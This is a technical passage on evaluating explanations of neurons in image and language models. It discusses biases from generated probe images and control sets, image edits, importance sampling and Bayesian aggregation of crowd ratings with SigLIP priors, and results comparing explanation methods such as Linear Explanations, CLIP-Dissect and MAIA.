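Kopf and colleagues generated 50 images each for "pug", "ladybug" and every broader WordNet term above them, up to "entity". They found no tendency for images of broader concepts to differ more from each other. The test started from only two concepts, but it suggests that an image generator may show only a narrow selection of a broad category. If it draws mostly dogs for "animal", a neuron that responds to dogs will appear to respond to animals in general.

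### What else the output shows

Generated images may activate a neuron because of something other than the intended concept. A generator might put huskies in snow by default, and the explanation "husky" would then get a high score for a neuron that responds to snow. The prompt template can also cause this problem. If a neuron responds to blurred backgrounds, a template that specifies close-ups could raise the scores of many unrelated explanations.

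CoSy's test with random class names suggests that output neurons respond little to the style of generated images. Images generated from random class names activated these neurons no more than ordinary photographs did, even though they came from the same generator and template as images of the correct class. Generated images of the correct class activated the neurons slightly more than real photographs of that class, but the two distributions largely overlapped. Neurons in hidden layers could be more sensitive to style, but the test didn't include them. An evaluator could check any neuron with little extra work by using the images generated for other neurons' explanations as a second control set, since these have the same style but mostly different content.

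A generator's quirks can also raise the scores of an explanation method that uses it. LINE and CoSy both rely on SDXL, and LINE's explanations had an average inverse AUC of 0.95 on CoSy, against 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect's. When the LINE researchers switched LINE to another generator, FLUX, but left CoSy unchanged, LINE's CoSy scores fell, though they stayed above those of the other methods. The two versions of LINE did about equally well when SigLIP supplied the labels. The FLUX explanations were therefore probably no worse, and part of the original score came from LINE and CoSy sharing a generator.

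Astolfi and colleagues tested more directly whether generated images can replace real ones. They used Flux 1.1 Schnell, GPT-Image-1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to generate 200 images per concept, and collected 3,860 real images of the same 41 concepts, such as "striped", "leather" and "steeple". From each set they computed a concept activation vector, a direction in a classifier's activation space that points from unrelated images towards images of the concept. They then used the vector to estimate how important the concept is to a related class, such as "striped" to "zebra". The table gives the main results of their four analyses. Results are averaged over concepts and four classifiers, except that the second row uses CLIP embeddings.

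| Measure | Real images | Flux | GPT-Image-1 | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the vector from real images | – | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Similarity among images of one concept | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Difference in importance from real images | – | 0.039 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Fall in importance after an edit removes the concept | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.016 |

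The vectors from generated and real images were clearly related but far from identical, and their similarity varied widely by concept and generator. For "cast iron" it was at most 0.31 with every generator. For "cloister" it was 0.89 with Stable Diffusion and 0.39 with GPT-Image-1. Changing the set of photographs can have an even larger effect. Ramaswamy and colleagues, using a different method, trained directions on two annotated datasets and found them almost unrelated.

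The differences in importance were larger than the average effect of removing the concept from the class images. That effect was about half as large with generated concept images as with real ones. Astolfi and colleagues conclude that generated images don't reproduce the explanations that real images give. They studied concept vectors, not scores of neuron explanations, so their figures don't measure the error in a CoSy score.

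The second row of the table matters most for scoring neurons because it shows how little the generated images vary. Suppose a neuron activates on dogs that face the camera but not on dogs seen from the side or from behind. If 95% of the generated dogs face the camera, compared with 40% of the dogs in real photographs, "dog" will have a precision of 0.95 instead of 0.40. Generating more images from the same prompt doesn't help, because a bias in how the generator draws a concept would recur with every seed. The score can therefore be repeatable despite such a bias. When Kopf and colleagues repeated the generation with ten random seeds for six ImageNet classes, the average inverse AUC varied by only 0.0007.

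Varied prompts should help more. LINE's template includes a random camera angle and type of lighting for each image. An evaluator could also vary the setting, the pose or the number of objects, and check the result against any available real examples.

### Concepts in the control set

CoSy treats every control photograph as lacking the concept, but the control photographs come from ImageNet, which contains many images of common concepts such as dogs. For a concept like this, the control set may contain far more examples than the generator produced.

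Take a perfect neuron with an activation of 1 on every image that contains the concept and 0 on all others. The evaluator generates $m=50$ images and uses $n=50{,}000$ controls, a share $q$ of which contain the concept. The neuron activates on all 50 generated images and on $qn$ controls, which the evaluator counts as mistakes. Recall and inverse AUC, with half credit for ties, are therefore

$$s_{\text{recall}}=\frac{m}{m+qn}, \qquad s_{\text{inverse AUC}}=1-\frac{q}{2}$$

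| Controls with the concept | Recall | F1 | Correlation | Inverse AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% (50 images) | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.9995 |
| 5% (2,500 images) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.975 |

All of these scores are for a correct explanation of a perfect neuron. Recall, F1 and correlation also depend on how many images the evaluator generates. With 5,000 images instead of 50, recall in the last row would be 0.67 for the same neuron and explanation. Inverse AUC barely falls, and Puri and colleagues mention this robustness as an advantage of their metric.

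Kopf and colleagues repeated their test of output neurons after removing each neuron's class from the control set. The average inverse AUC of the correct names was the same to two decimals. The formula predicts this because one class makes up only 0.1% of the photographs, so the result is weak evidence about concepts that are much more common.

The scaled MAD is less robust than inverse AUC because control images that contain the concept increase the standard deviation in its denominator. For the perfect neuron, the scaled MAD falls from 31.6 when 0.1% of the controls contain the concept to 4.4 when 5% do. This doesn't change the order of explanations for one neuron, but a neuron for a common concept will score lower than an equally good one for a rare concept.

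### Why "black dog" scores as well as "dog"

Metrics that tolerate missing labels fail the missing labels test, so they can't detect an explanation that is too narrow. Suppose a neuron activates equally on all dogs, 5% of the control photographs show a dog, and a fifth of those dogs are black. The evaluator generates 50 images each for "dog" and "black dog". All 100 activate the neuron, so the two explanations get identical scores on every metric. For comparison, assume 30% of both generated and real animals are dogs.

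| Explanation | Precision, generated | Inverse AUC, generated | F1 on photographs with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.975 | 1 |
| black dog | 1 | 0.975 | 0.33 |
| animal | 0.3 | 0.625 | 0.46 |

Generated images show that "animal" is too broad, but they can't distinguish "black dog" from "dog", and they wouldn't distinguish "black dog on a red sofa" from "dog" either. With correct labels on real photographs, "black dog" has a lower F1 than "dog" or "animal", because it misses four fifths of the dogs that activate the neuron.

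If the neuron responds more strongly to some dogs than to others, the narrow explanation can score higher than the broad one. With an average activation of 8 on Labradors and 6 on dogs in general, "Labrador" has a higher MAD than "dog". This could bias a search such as LINE's towards narrow concepts. LINE's final step therefore proposes a broader concept, but that concept is still chosen only if it has the highest average activation. For the weightlifting neuron, the broader proposal was "table-based exercise", which scored lower than "weightlifting". The score doesn't measure which of the two better describes the neuron's full range of activations.

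The same weakness affects units with several unrelated meanings. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives such features several descriptions and scores each using a control dataset. One feature in GPT-2 XL has descriptions that include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles. If texts about quantities reliably activate this feature, "quantities" would get a high score on generated text even though it leaves out the other meanings. Puri and colleagues had a language model label natural texts and found features whose description captured the main concept but whose strong activations often had other causes.

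Labelling the control set would solve the problem if the evaluator also changed the metric. If the evaluator removed exactly the photographs that fit each explanation, "dog" would have a recall of 1, while "black dog" would have a recall of only 0.02 because 2,000 dogs of other colours would remain among the controls. Its inverse AUC, however, would still be 0.98. Existing annotations may not be good enough for this labelling. Dalal and colleagues found those of the scene dataset ADE20K too incomplete and had crowd workers add missing labels to 1,050 images. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest having a model label all inputs, both generated and natural, or taking recall from another source. All of these options require the labelling that generation was meant to avoid.

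### Testing rare concepts

The main advantage of generated inputs is that an evaluator can test concepts that are rare or have no labels. A set of 50,000 photographs may contain only 50 examples of a rare concept, which leaves a margin of error of about 0.19 in precision. The three graphics cards that Kopf and colleagues used could generate 1,000 images in about 80 minutes, enough to reduce the margin to about 0.04. This margin covers only sampling error, not differences between generated and real images.

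Generated inputs also let the evaluator test concepts outside a fixed vocabulary. On average, 25% of LINE's final explanations were concepts that the language model had proposed, not ImageNet class names. One was "weightlifting", and testing it required no new annotations.

### Controlled edits

Evaluators can also generate inputs that separate a concept from something that usually appears with it. For the husky example, they could generate images of huskies in snow, huskies on a beach, snowy fields without dogs, and beaches without dogs. Suppose the neuron's average activations on these are 9, 1, 8 and 0. Adding snow raises the activation by 8 whether or not a husky is present, and adding a husky raises it by only 1, so the neuron responds mainly to snow. In a photograph collection where nearly all huskies stand in snow, evaluators might not find enough huskies on beaches to make this comparison.

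Editing an existing image keeps more of the scene constant than generating a new one. LINE used an image-editing model to remove the object named in a neuron's explanation. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding neuron's activation almost to zero, which is stronger evidence for the explanation than a correlation across different photographs. But the editing model sometimes left the object in place or added artefacts. When an edit had no effect, or an unexpected one, the researchers couldn't always tell whether the explanation was wrong or the edit was faulty.

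Removing an unrelated object of similar size would be a useful comparison, since it would show how much the activation changes after any edit. Klotz and colleagues edited bird and scene images and found that features often switched on or off when the edit should not have affected them. An edit can also remove too much. If the steam disappears with the train, we can't tell which of the two the neuron detects.

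For text, *AxBench* (2025) includes a prompt for inserting one word into the middle of a passage so that the passage expresses a concept. The language model making the edit must keep the passage about the same length and avoid a specified contrasting concept. In a language model that processes text from left to right, activations before the inserted word stay exactly the same, so any change must come from the word or its effect on later tokens. Inserting an unrelated word at the same place would show how much of the change is specific to the concept.

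For *CE-Bench* (2025), GPT-4.1 wrote five pairs of contrasting stories on each of 1,000 subjects, giving 5,000 pairs for evaluating SAEs. Whole stories are closer to natural text than a passage with an inserted word, but the two stories in a pair can differ in tone, setting and vocabulary as well as in the intended contrast.

Some concepts are hard to edit in an image. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, generated pairs of images meant to differ in only one concept and showed them to a multimodal model, which wrote the explanations. They then scored the explanations by having a model label other images. For faces, explanations written from the pairs had an F1 of 67.2%, against 65.9% for those written from comparisons with random images. The pairs did worse than random images for tissue samples (60.5% against 68.4%) and satellite images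 (65.2% against 69.6%). The researchers attribute this to the kind of concept. An editor can remove glasses from a face and leave the rest unchanged, but removing "open water" from a satellite image may mean replacing the whole picture. The researchers used the pairs only to write explanations, but a scoring method based on edits would face the same difficulty.

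## Combining sources and comparing them on the same neurons

An evaluator can use an image-text model to choose which images people should rate, to correct the ratings afterwards, or both. *Beyond Top Activations* uses SigLIP for both. If SigLIP only chooses the images, its mistakes make the score less precise but don't bias it, though they can if its predictions also enter the labels. More generally, Hamilton, Lai and colleagues (2026) write in *Scalable Model-Assisted Multi-Target Estimation in Large Image Collections* that scientists increasingly use vision models as measuring tools and that prediction errors bias their estimates.

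### Letting a model choose the images

Correlation is an average over images, so an evaluator can estimate it from a sample. Let $\bar a_i$ and $\bar c_i$ be the activation and the concept label of image $i$, each with its mean subtracted and divided by its standard deviation. Then

$$\rho=\sum_i p_i\,\bar a_i\,\bar c_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}$$

Drawing images uniformly often misses rare concepts. If one image in a thousand contains the concept, 84% of samples of 180 images will contain no example of it.

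Importance sampling draws image $i$ with some other probability $q_i$ and multiplies its term by $p_i/q_i$. Images that the evaluator draws too often then count for less, and the expected result stays the same. The sampling error is smallest when

$$q_i^{*}\propto |\bar a_i\,\bar c_i|$$

so the evaluator should mostly draw images that contribute a lot to the correlation. If all the terms had the same sign, every weighted draw would have the same value and a single image would give the exact answer.

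The evaluator can't compute $q^{*}$, because it depends on the labels that the raters have yet to supply. Model-guided importance sampling therefore uses SigLIP's predictions in place of $\bar c_i$ and mixes the result with uniform sampling:

$$q_i=(1-\gamma)\,q_i^{\text{SigLIP}}+\gamma\,p_i,\qquad \gamma=0.2$$

The uniform part makes it possible to select images that SigLIP missed. It also caps every weight at $1/\gamma=5$, so no single image can dominate the estimate. In simulations, adding it reduced the error by about 10%.

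Suppose 50 of 50,000 images show a flamingo, and SigLIP's part of the distribution is spread evenly over 200 images, including all 50 flamingos. Each of the 200 then has a weight of about 0.005, and every other image has a weight of 5. A sample of 180 contains about 36 flamingos, 108 other images from those 200, and 36 random images. The estimated prevalence is $36\times0.005/180=0.001$, which matches the true rate of 50 in 50,000 even though a fifth of the sample shows flamingos.

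How much this helps depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. The researchers tested the sampling on 2,048 ResNet-50 neurons, using 180 images per neuron and ImageNet's labels instead of human raters. The table shows the average error as a share of the true correlation.

| AUC of SigLIP's labels | Error, uniform sampling | Error, SigLIP-guided sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 1 | 68% | 9% |
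| 0.95 to 0.99 | 51% | 21% |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 41% | 35% |
| below 0.6 | 27% | 27% |

Uniform sampling did worst on the concepts that SigLIP recognises best, probably because many of these are specific classes with few images. Where SigLIP was hardly better than chance, guided sampling did no harm. The researchers think this is because guided sampling still favours strongly activating images, whatever SigLIP predicts.

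An evaluator can also choose images by activation alone, without SigLIP. The best version, which used the squared activation, was much better than uniform sampling but worse than the SigLIP-guided method. This approach would suit concepts that no image-text model can recognise, and evaluators who want to avoid using such models.

### Turning ratings into a probability

Reweighting makes wrong ratings more damaging. In the flamingo example, if a rater wrongly marks one of the 36 random images as a flamingo, the mistake adds $5/180$, or 0.028, to the estimated prevalence, whose true value is 0.001. At the crowd workers' error rate of 23%, a single rater would make about eight such mistakes.

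Bayesian rating aggregation reduces the damage by taking into account how likely the concept was before anyone rated the image. Let $\pi$ be this prior probability and $\eta$ the raters' error rate. If $k$ of $m$ raters mark the concept as present, the label is

$$[c_t]_i=\frac{\pi\,(1-\eta)^k\,\eta^{m-k}}{\pi\,(1-\eta)^k\,\eta^{m-k}+(1-\pi)\,\eta^k\,(1-\eta)^{m-k}}$$

The study uses two kinds of prior. The uniform prior is 5% for every image and concept, so the labels depend only on the ratings. The SigLIP prior is SigLIP's probability for each image and concept, so the labels combine human ratings with the model's predictions.

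Suppose two of three raters see the concept. With $\eta=0.23$, this result has a probability of $3\times0.77^2\times0.23=0.41$ if the concept is present and $3\times0.23^2\times0.77=0.12$ if it is absent, so the ratings multiply the odds that it is present by 3.35. With a 5% prior, the odds rise from 0.053 to 0.18, a probability of 0.15. With a 90% prior from SigLIP, they rise from 9 to 30, a probability of 0.97.

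| Raters who see the concept | Average | Majority vote | 5% prior | 90% SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.997 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.19 |

With the 5% prior, a unanimous "yes" gets a label of 0.66. This low value matters less than the ratio between labels for images with and without the concept, because multiplying all labels by the same number leaves the correlation unchanged. Averaging three ratings gives a mean label of 0.77 for images with the concept and 0.23 for images without it, a ratio of about three. The 5% prior gives 0.37 and 0.03, a ratio of about eleven. This explains why the exact prior made little difference in the researchers' tests, where any value from 2% to 20% worked well.

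A confident SigLIP prior can outweigh the raters' answers. With a prior of 90%, the label is still 0.73 when two of the three raters don't see the concept. In the first version of their study, Oikarinen and colleagues restricted the prior to between 0.001 and 0.999. At the upper limit, the label would still be 0.96 after all three raters had answered "no", and it would take six such answers to bring it below one half. The prior corrects careless raters when SigLIP is right, but it hides the mistakes that the rating task was supposed to reveal when SigLIP is wrong.

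### Testing the two methods

The researchers tested both methods on crowd ratings (10 neurons, 600 images each, nine raters per image) and in a simulation with 23% label errors, the rate they had estimated from those ratings. Each neuron's explanation was an ImageNet class, or a broader class, that matched its activations well. The researchers could therefore use the correlation computed from ImageNet's labels on the full dataset as a reference value and measure how far estimates from smaller subsets of the ratings differed from it.

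For the same accuracy, guided sampling needed about 13 times fewer images, and Bayesian aggregation needed about three times fewer ratings per image. Together they cut the cost about 40-fold compared with uniform sampling and majority votes, from about $90,000 to $2,160 for 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs.

The factor of 40 is an average and won't apply to every explanation, since guided sampling hardly helps when SigLIP can't recognise the concept. The factor also depends on the test. The estimate was 150-fold in the first version of the study, which used five neurons and a lower error rate.

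With a fixed number of ratings, using more images means using fewer raters per image. Fewer raters per image worked better when the total number of ratings was small, and more worked better when it was large. The researchers chose 180 images and three raters per image, at about $2.20 per pair. Their tests suggested an average error of about 25% with the uniform prior and 20% with the SigLIP prior, so an estimate of a true correlation of 0.20 would typically be off by 0.05 or 0.04, respectively.

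Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* discusses the same choice for AI benchmarks in general. It reports that one to five raters per item is usual, and that this is often too few to capture natural disagreement. But the right number depends on the purpose. For estimating one correlation, rating a second image can help more than getting a second rating of the first. To find out whether people understand a vague explanation in the same way, an evaluator needs many ratings of each image.

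### Which source is most accurate for the money

On the same validation data, SigLIP's labels alone were about as accurate as 800 human ratings per pair with the uniform prior, or 100 ratings with the SigLIP prior.

| Ratings per pair | Cost per pair | Most accurate labels |
|---|---|---|
| fewer than 100 | under $0.40 | SigLIP alone |
| 100 to 1,000 | $0.40 to $4 | human ratings with the SigLIP prior |
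| more than 1,000 | over $4 | human ratings with the uniform prior |

Collecting more ratings reduces random human error but doesn't change SigLIP's errors, which is probably why the SigLIP prior helps when there are few ratings and hurts when there are many.

*Beyond Top Activations* describes SigLIP's labels as a reliable, cheap alternative with only about 15% more error than the human study, but calls human evaluation "the gold standard". The human study in this comparison used the SigLIP prior, so its labels came partly from SigLIP. With 540 ratings per pair, as in the main study, purely human labels were less accurate than SigLIP's. On this test, human labels deserve to be called the gold standard only above about 1,000 ratings per pair. Collecting that many is feasible, since it would cost a little over $4,000 for 1,000 pairs, about twice what the researchers spent.

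However, the test probably favoured SigLIP. The validation concepts were ImageNet classes, which suit image-text models. Oikarinen and Weng had also tuned SigLIP's probabilities to match ImageNet's labels, and the test used those same labels as its reference. The researchers did pick clear concepts, which made the task easier for people too.

Image-text models do badly on concepts such as a bird's wing colour or a sign of disease, so human raters could overtake SigLIP on these with far fewer ratings. An expert might need only a few dozen images to show that SigLIP's labels are useless. The figure of 800 ratings comes from ten ImageNet concepts and shouldn't be treated as a general threshold.

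Another reason to prefer human labels is that accuracy against ImageNet doesn't measure whether a model interprets an explanation as a human reader would.

### Five explanation methods, three sets of labels

The main study compared five methods on 100 random neurons in ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer, which gave 1,000 pairs of neurons and explanations. Four of the methods were CLIP-Dissect, INVERT, MAIA and a version of Linear Explanations that uses SigLIP's labels to choose a single concept. The fifth, Describe-and-Dissect, uses language models to write a description based on the images that activate a neuron most.

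The table shows average correlations. The "SigLIP" columns cover every neuron in the layer for all methods except MAIA, which was too expensive to run on more than 100 neurons per network. The other columns cover the 100 neurons in the study. "Ratings" means human ratings with the uniform prior, and "both" means ratings with the SigLIP prior.

| Method | ResNet-50, ratings | ResNet-50, both | ResNet-50, SigLIP | Transformer, ratings | Transformer, both | Transformer, SigLIP |
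|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.241 | 0.102 | 0.245 | 0.297 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.190 | 0.093 | 0.157 | 0.185 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.187 | 0.064 | 0.117 | 0.134 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.153 | 0.069 | 0.090 | 0.105 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.140 | 0.056 | 0.126 | 0.150 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. The researchers think this is because it is the only one of the five methods that fits the whole range of activations. Descriptions from the two methods based on language models tended to be too specific to a neuron's strongest activations, and they varied more in quality.

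The researchers describe the order of the methods as quite consistent, which is true of the winner but less true of the rest. On the transformer, MAIA ranked last according to the human ratings and third according to SigLIP. When the two sources were combined, MAIA was third and the whole order matched SigLIP's. The human ratings don't clearly contradict this order, since they put the lower three methods within about one standard error of each other. But the combined labels don't independently confirm SigLIP's ranking, because they include SigLIP's own labels.

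The researchers also used SigLIP's labels to select methods for the study, first scoring eight methods and then keeping five for human rating. They left out a version of Linear Explanations that uses ImageNet's labels to choose concepts, although it had scored higher than MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect on both networks. Human ratings of that version would have helped show whether the other version gained an unfair advantage by using SigLIP to choose its explanations.

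### Less noise or shared bias

With the uniform prior, Linear Explanations did significantly better than INVERT, Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA on both networks. One of these six results ($p=0.043$) is weak after so many comparisons. Only the lead of Linear Explanations over CLIP-Dissect depended on the prior.

| Linear Explanations against CLIP-Dissect | Lead, uniform prior | p-value | Lead, SigLIP prior | p-value |
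|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.024 | 0.06 | 0.045 | 0.002 |
| Vision transformer | 0.008 | 0.43 | 0.088 | 0.004 |

The SigLIP prior may have removed noise and revealed a real difference. Wrong positive labels shrink the correlations of rare concepts most. SigLIP gives most images a very low probability for a rare concept, so the prior removes many of these errors. A method that names rare, specific concepts should then gain more than one that names common ones. Scores also rose for methods that don't use SigLIP. On ResNet-50, INVERT's score rose by 51%, compared with 43% for Linear Explanations. On the transformer, the scores of MAIA and Linear Explanations both more than doubled. A bias towards explanations chosen with SigLIP can't account for the gains of INVERT and MAIA.

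The other reading is that the same SigLIP errors affected both the explanations and the priors. If SigLIP misclassifies snowy scenes as huskies, Linear Explanations may choose "husky" for a snow neuron, and a snowy field without a dog may get a prior of 0.9. Even if two of three raters see no husky, the label is still 0.73, which matches the neuron's strong activation, so the prior raises the score of a wrong explanation.

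On the transformer, the lead grew tenfold while the standard errors of both methods' averages also grew, which is hard to explain by a simple reduction in random variation. Lower label noise can widen the spread of scores, because noise compresses the differences between good and bad explanations. Shared errors could also widen it by raising the scores of only some neurons, and both effects may well be present.

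Repeating the analysis with SigLIP 2 as the prior gave very similar results. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one particular model, but SigLIP 2 is SigLIP's direct successor and could share many of its mistakes.

A different experiment gives some support to the first reading. For each class in three datasets that the ResNet-50 network had not been trained on, the researchers found the neuron whose explanation was closest in meaning to the class name. They then used the datasets' own labels to measure how well that neuron detected the class.

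| Explanations from | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.787 | 0.746 | 0.727 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.763 | 0.727 | 0.726 |
| INVERT | 0.751 | 0.733 | 0.679 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.697 | 0.723 | 0.692 |

The figures are average AUCs. Linear Explanations again came first, and none of the test labels came from SigLIP. But Linear Explanations had only a small lead over CLIP-Dissect, which almost disappeared on Places365. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and the experiment covered only ResNet-50, whereas the prior made the most difference on the transformer.

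More careful labels would be a better way to decide. People who don't know which method produced which explanation could rate a sample of images for the neurons whose scores the SigLIP prior changed most. A paired test would also help, because both methods explained the same 100 neurons. The researchers used a two-sample test, which treats the two methods' scores as independent.

An evaluator could also use SigLIP's predictions without making them a prior. Survey statisticians use a difference estimator for such cases. Let $m_i$ be the model's label for image $i$ and $r_i$ the human label for an image in the rated sample $S$, which has $n$ images. The estimated prevalence is

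$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{D}} m_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{p_i}{q_i}\,(r_i-m_i)$$

The first term is the model's estimate for the whole dataset, and the second corrects that estimate using the model's average error on the rated images. If SigLIP marks 100 of 10,000 images as huskies and the ratings suggest that 90 of these are wrong, the estimated share of huskies falls from 0.01 to about 0.001. The same correction works for the average product of label and activation, which the evaluator can use to calculate the correlation. SigLIP's mistakes, including high-confidence ones, then no longer bias the averages, but the raters' mistakes still do.

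### Neurons with known concepts

When two label sources disagree about a hidden neuron, nobody can say which is right. Output neurons have known explanations, so a test by Oikarinen and colleagues on these neurons allows a direct comparison of dataset labels and SigLIP's labels. The test measured how reliably the right explanations outscored the wrong ones (1 is perfect).

The test covered 1,000 ImageNet classes, those classes plus 400 broader ones, and 365 scenes. The table gives results for ordinary correlation and for correlation on a sample of 25 top-activating and 25 random images.

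| Concepts | All images, dataset labels | All images, SigLIP | 50 images, dataset labels | 50 images, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet classes and broader classes | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Places365 scenes | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.53 |

For single ImageNet classes, SigLIP's labels are nearly as good as the annotations. They are weaker for broader classes, which matters more for hidden neurons because explaining one usually means deciding how general the concept should be.

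The last two columns show what can happen when an evaluator saves money by both taking a small sample and labelling it with SigLIP. On ImageNet classes, the small sample did no harm with correct labels, and SigLIP's labels did little harm when the evaluator used all images, but combining the two lowered the result to 0.73. With only 50 images, a few wrong labels can change the correlation a good deal because there are too few other images to average them out. Since SigLIP can label the whole dataset cheaply, an evaluator who uses it has little reason to take a small sample.

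The label source also changed which metric worked best. Correlation did better than the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) in all three tests with dataset labels, but worse in all three with SigLIP's labels. This is likely because AUPRC depends only on how the labels rank the images, whereas correlation also depends on how large the label values are. If SigLIP's probabilities are too low for all images of one concept but not for another, AUPRC is unaffected.

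These results don't establish how well SigLIP would label attributes such as bill shape. The paper includes a test on bird attributes, but describes the labels as the dataset's own in one place and as SigLIP's in another. Output neurons are also unusually easy to explain.

### Precision from one source, recall from another

Sources can also supply different parts of a metric. Precision requires only inputs that contain the concept, which a generative model can produce. For recall, only the inputs that activate the unit need labels, and these are few enough for people or a language model to check.

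Huang and colleagues used both generated sentences and corpus text to score explanations of GPT-2's neurons. They measured precision on sentences that GPT-3.5 generated. For recall, they searched a large corpus for words and phrases that activated the neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fitted the explanation. They then combined precision and recall into an F1 score.

However, the combined score isn't the F1 of any single dataset. For the neuron that activates only on dogs facing the camera, "dog" has a recall of 1, but its F1 is 0.97 with generated images and 0.57 with photographs. The generator produces too many dogs facing the camera, which inflates precision, and the correct recall doesn't reveal this error.

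GPT-3.5 both writes the sentences and judges the phrases, so if it interprets an explanation more broadly than a reader would, it may write sentences and accept phrases that don't fit. The researchers' manual check should have limited this problem.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring recall with crowd workers and precision with generated inputs. Having three workers rate each of 50 activating images would cost $0.60 at the prices in *Beyond Top Activations*. The images should be chosen at random from all those that count as activating, because a score based only on the top 50 would ignore weaker activations.

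The paper also tests other pairs of metrics, combined by their harmonic mean, as F1 combines precision and recall. Pairing recall with inverse AUC looks convenient because raters could supply recall and generated inputs could supply inverse AUC. In the test with known neurons and broader classes, this pair scored 0.89 with dataset labels, slightly above F1. With SigLIP's labels it scored 0.008, close to chance, although each metric alone scored above 0.5. The paper doesn't explain the drop. A combination that works with clean labels evidently needs a separate test with the labels an evaluator will use.

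### Spreading a few expert labels

If the labels require an expert, even a few hundred ratings per explanation may be too many. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, use an image model to extend a small number of expert labels to the rest of a dataset. They developed the method for concept bottleneck models and didn't test it on neuron explanations, but it outputs a probability for each concept in each image, and these probabilities can serve as a concept vector.

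The method ignores how well an image matches the concept's name. It uses only the image embeddings, in which similar images lie close together, and fits a Gaussian process to the expert labels. A Gaussian process predicts the label of a new image from labelled images nearby and becomes less certain where there are none. The similarity of two images with embeddings $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{z}'$ is

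$$K(\mathbf{z},\mathbf{z}')=\alpha^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{z}'\rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

The method learns the scale $\alpha$ and the distance $\rho$ from the data. At a distance of $\rho$, the similarity is 61% of its maximum, and at $3\rho$ it is 1%, so a label mostly affects close neighbours.

The researchers started with 40 labelled images and added 60 at a time until they had 340. This was between 0.71% and 7% of the training images, depending on the dataset. The table shows the average AUC of the predicted concepts. DINO is an image model trained without captions.

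| Dataset | Share labelled | CLIP similarities, no expert labels | New network trained on the same share | Gaussian process, CLIP | Gaussian process, DINO | Network trained on all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | 0.71% | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Skin lesions | 4.8% | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| CUB birds | 7.0% | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

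On skin lesions, matching images to concept names with CLIP was barely better than chance, while a few hundred expert labels raised the AUC to about 0.9 with either image model. The embeddings contained differences between lesions that CLIP did not match to the concept names. Much of the gain comes from the expert labels, since a new network trained on the same share of labels also did far better than CLIP's similarities. On CelebA and skin lesions with DINO, a simple linear classifier did as well as the Gaussian process.

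The probabilities were also much better calibrated, meaning that concepts given a probability of 80% were present about 80% of the time. The calibration error was 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.77 to 0.89 for the method that used CLIP's similarities directly. Calibration matters if an evaluator uses the predictions as a prior for human ratings, because an overconfident prior can outweigh the ratings.

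Part of the advantage came from the choice of labels. The expert labelled the concepts the Gaussian process was least certain of, while the competing methods received labels for every concept. Debole and colleagues report that the Gaussian process still did better than those methods when the concepts for the expert to label were chosen at random.

An evaluator could reuse labels of this kind for every neuron with the same explanation, whereas the images in *Beyond Top Activations* suit one neuron's activations. If DINO supplied the embeddings, neither they nor the expert labels would come from a model trained on captions, so the evaluator could test explanations that CLIP or SigLIP had helped to choose, with less risk of repeating those models' mistakes.

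Rare concepts would be the main difficulty. In the four datasets, 12% to 22% of the concept labels are positive. If a concept appears in only one image in a thousand, 340 random images will usually contain no example of it, and the Gaussian process will have no positive labels to spread to other images. The evaluator would first have to find likely examples, for instance with SigLIP or by looking at strong activations, and then ask the expert about them.
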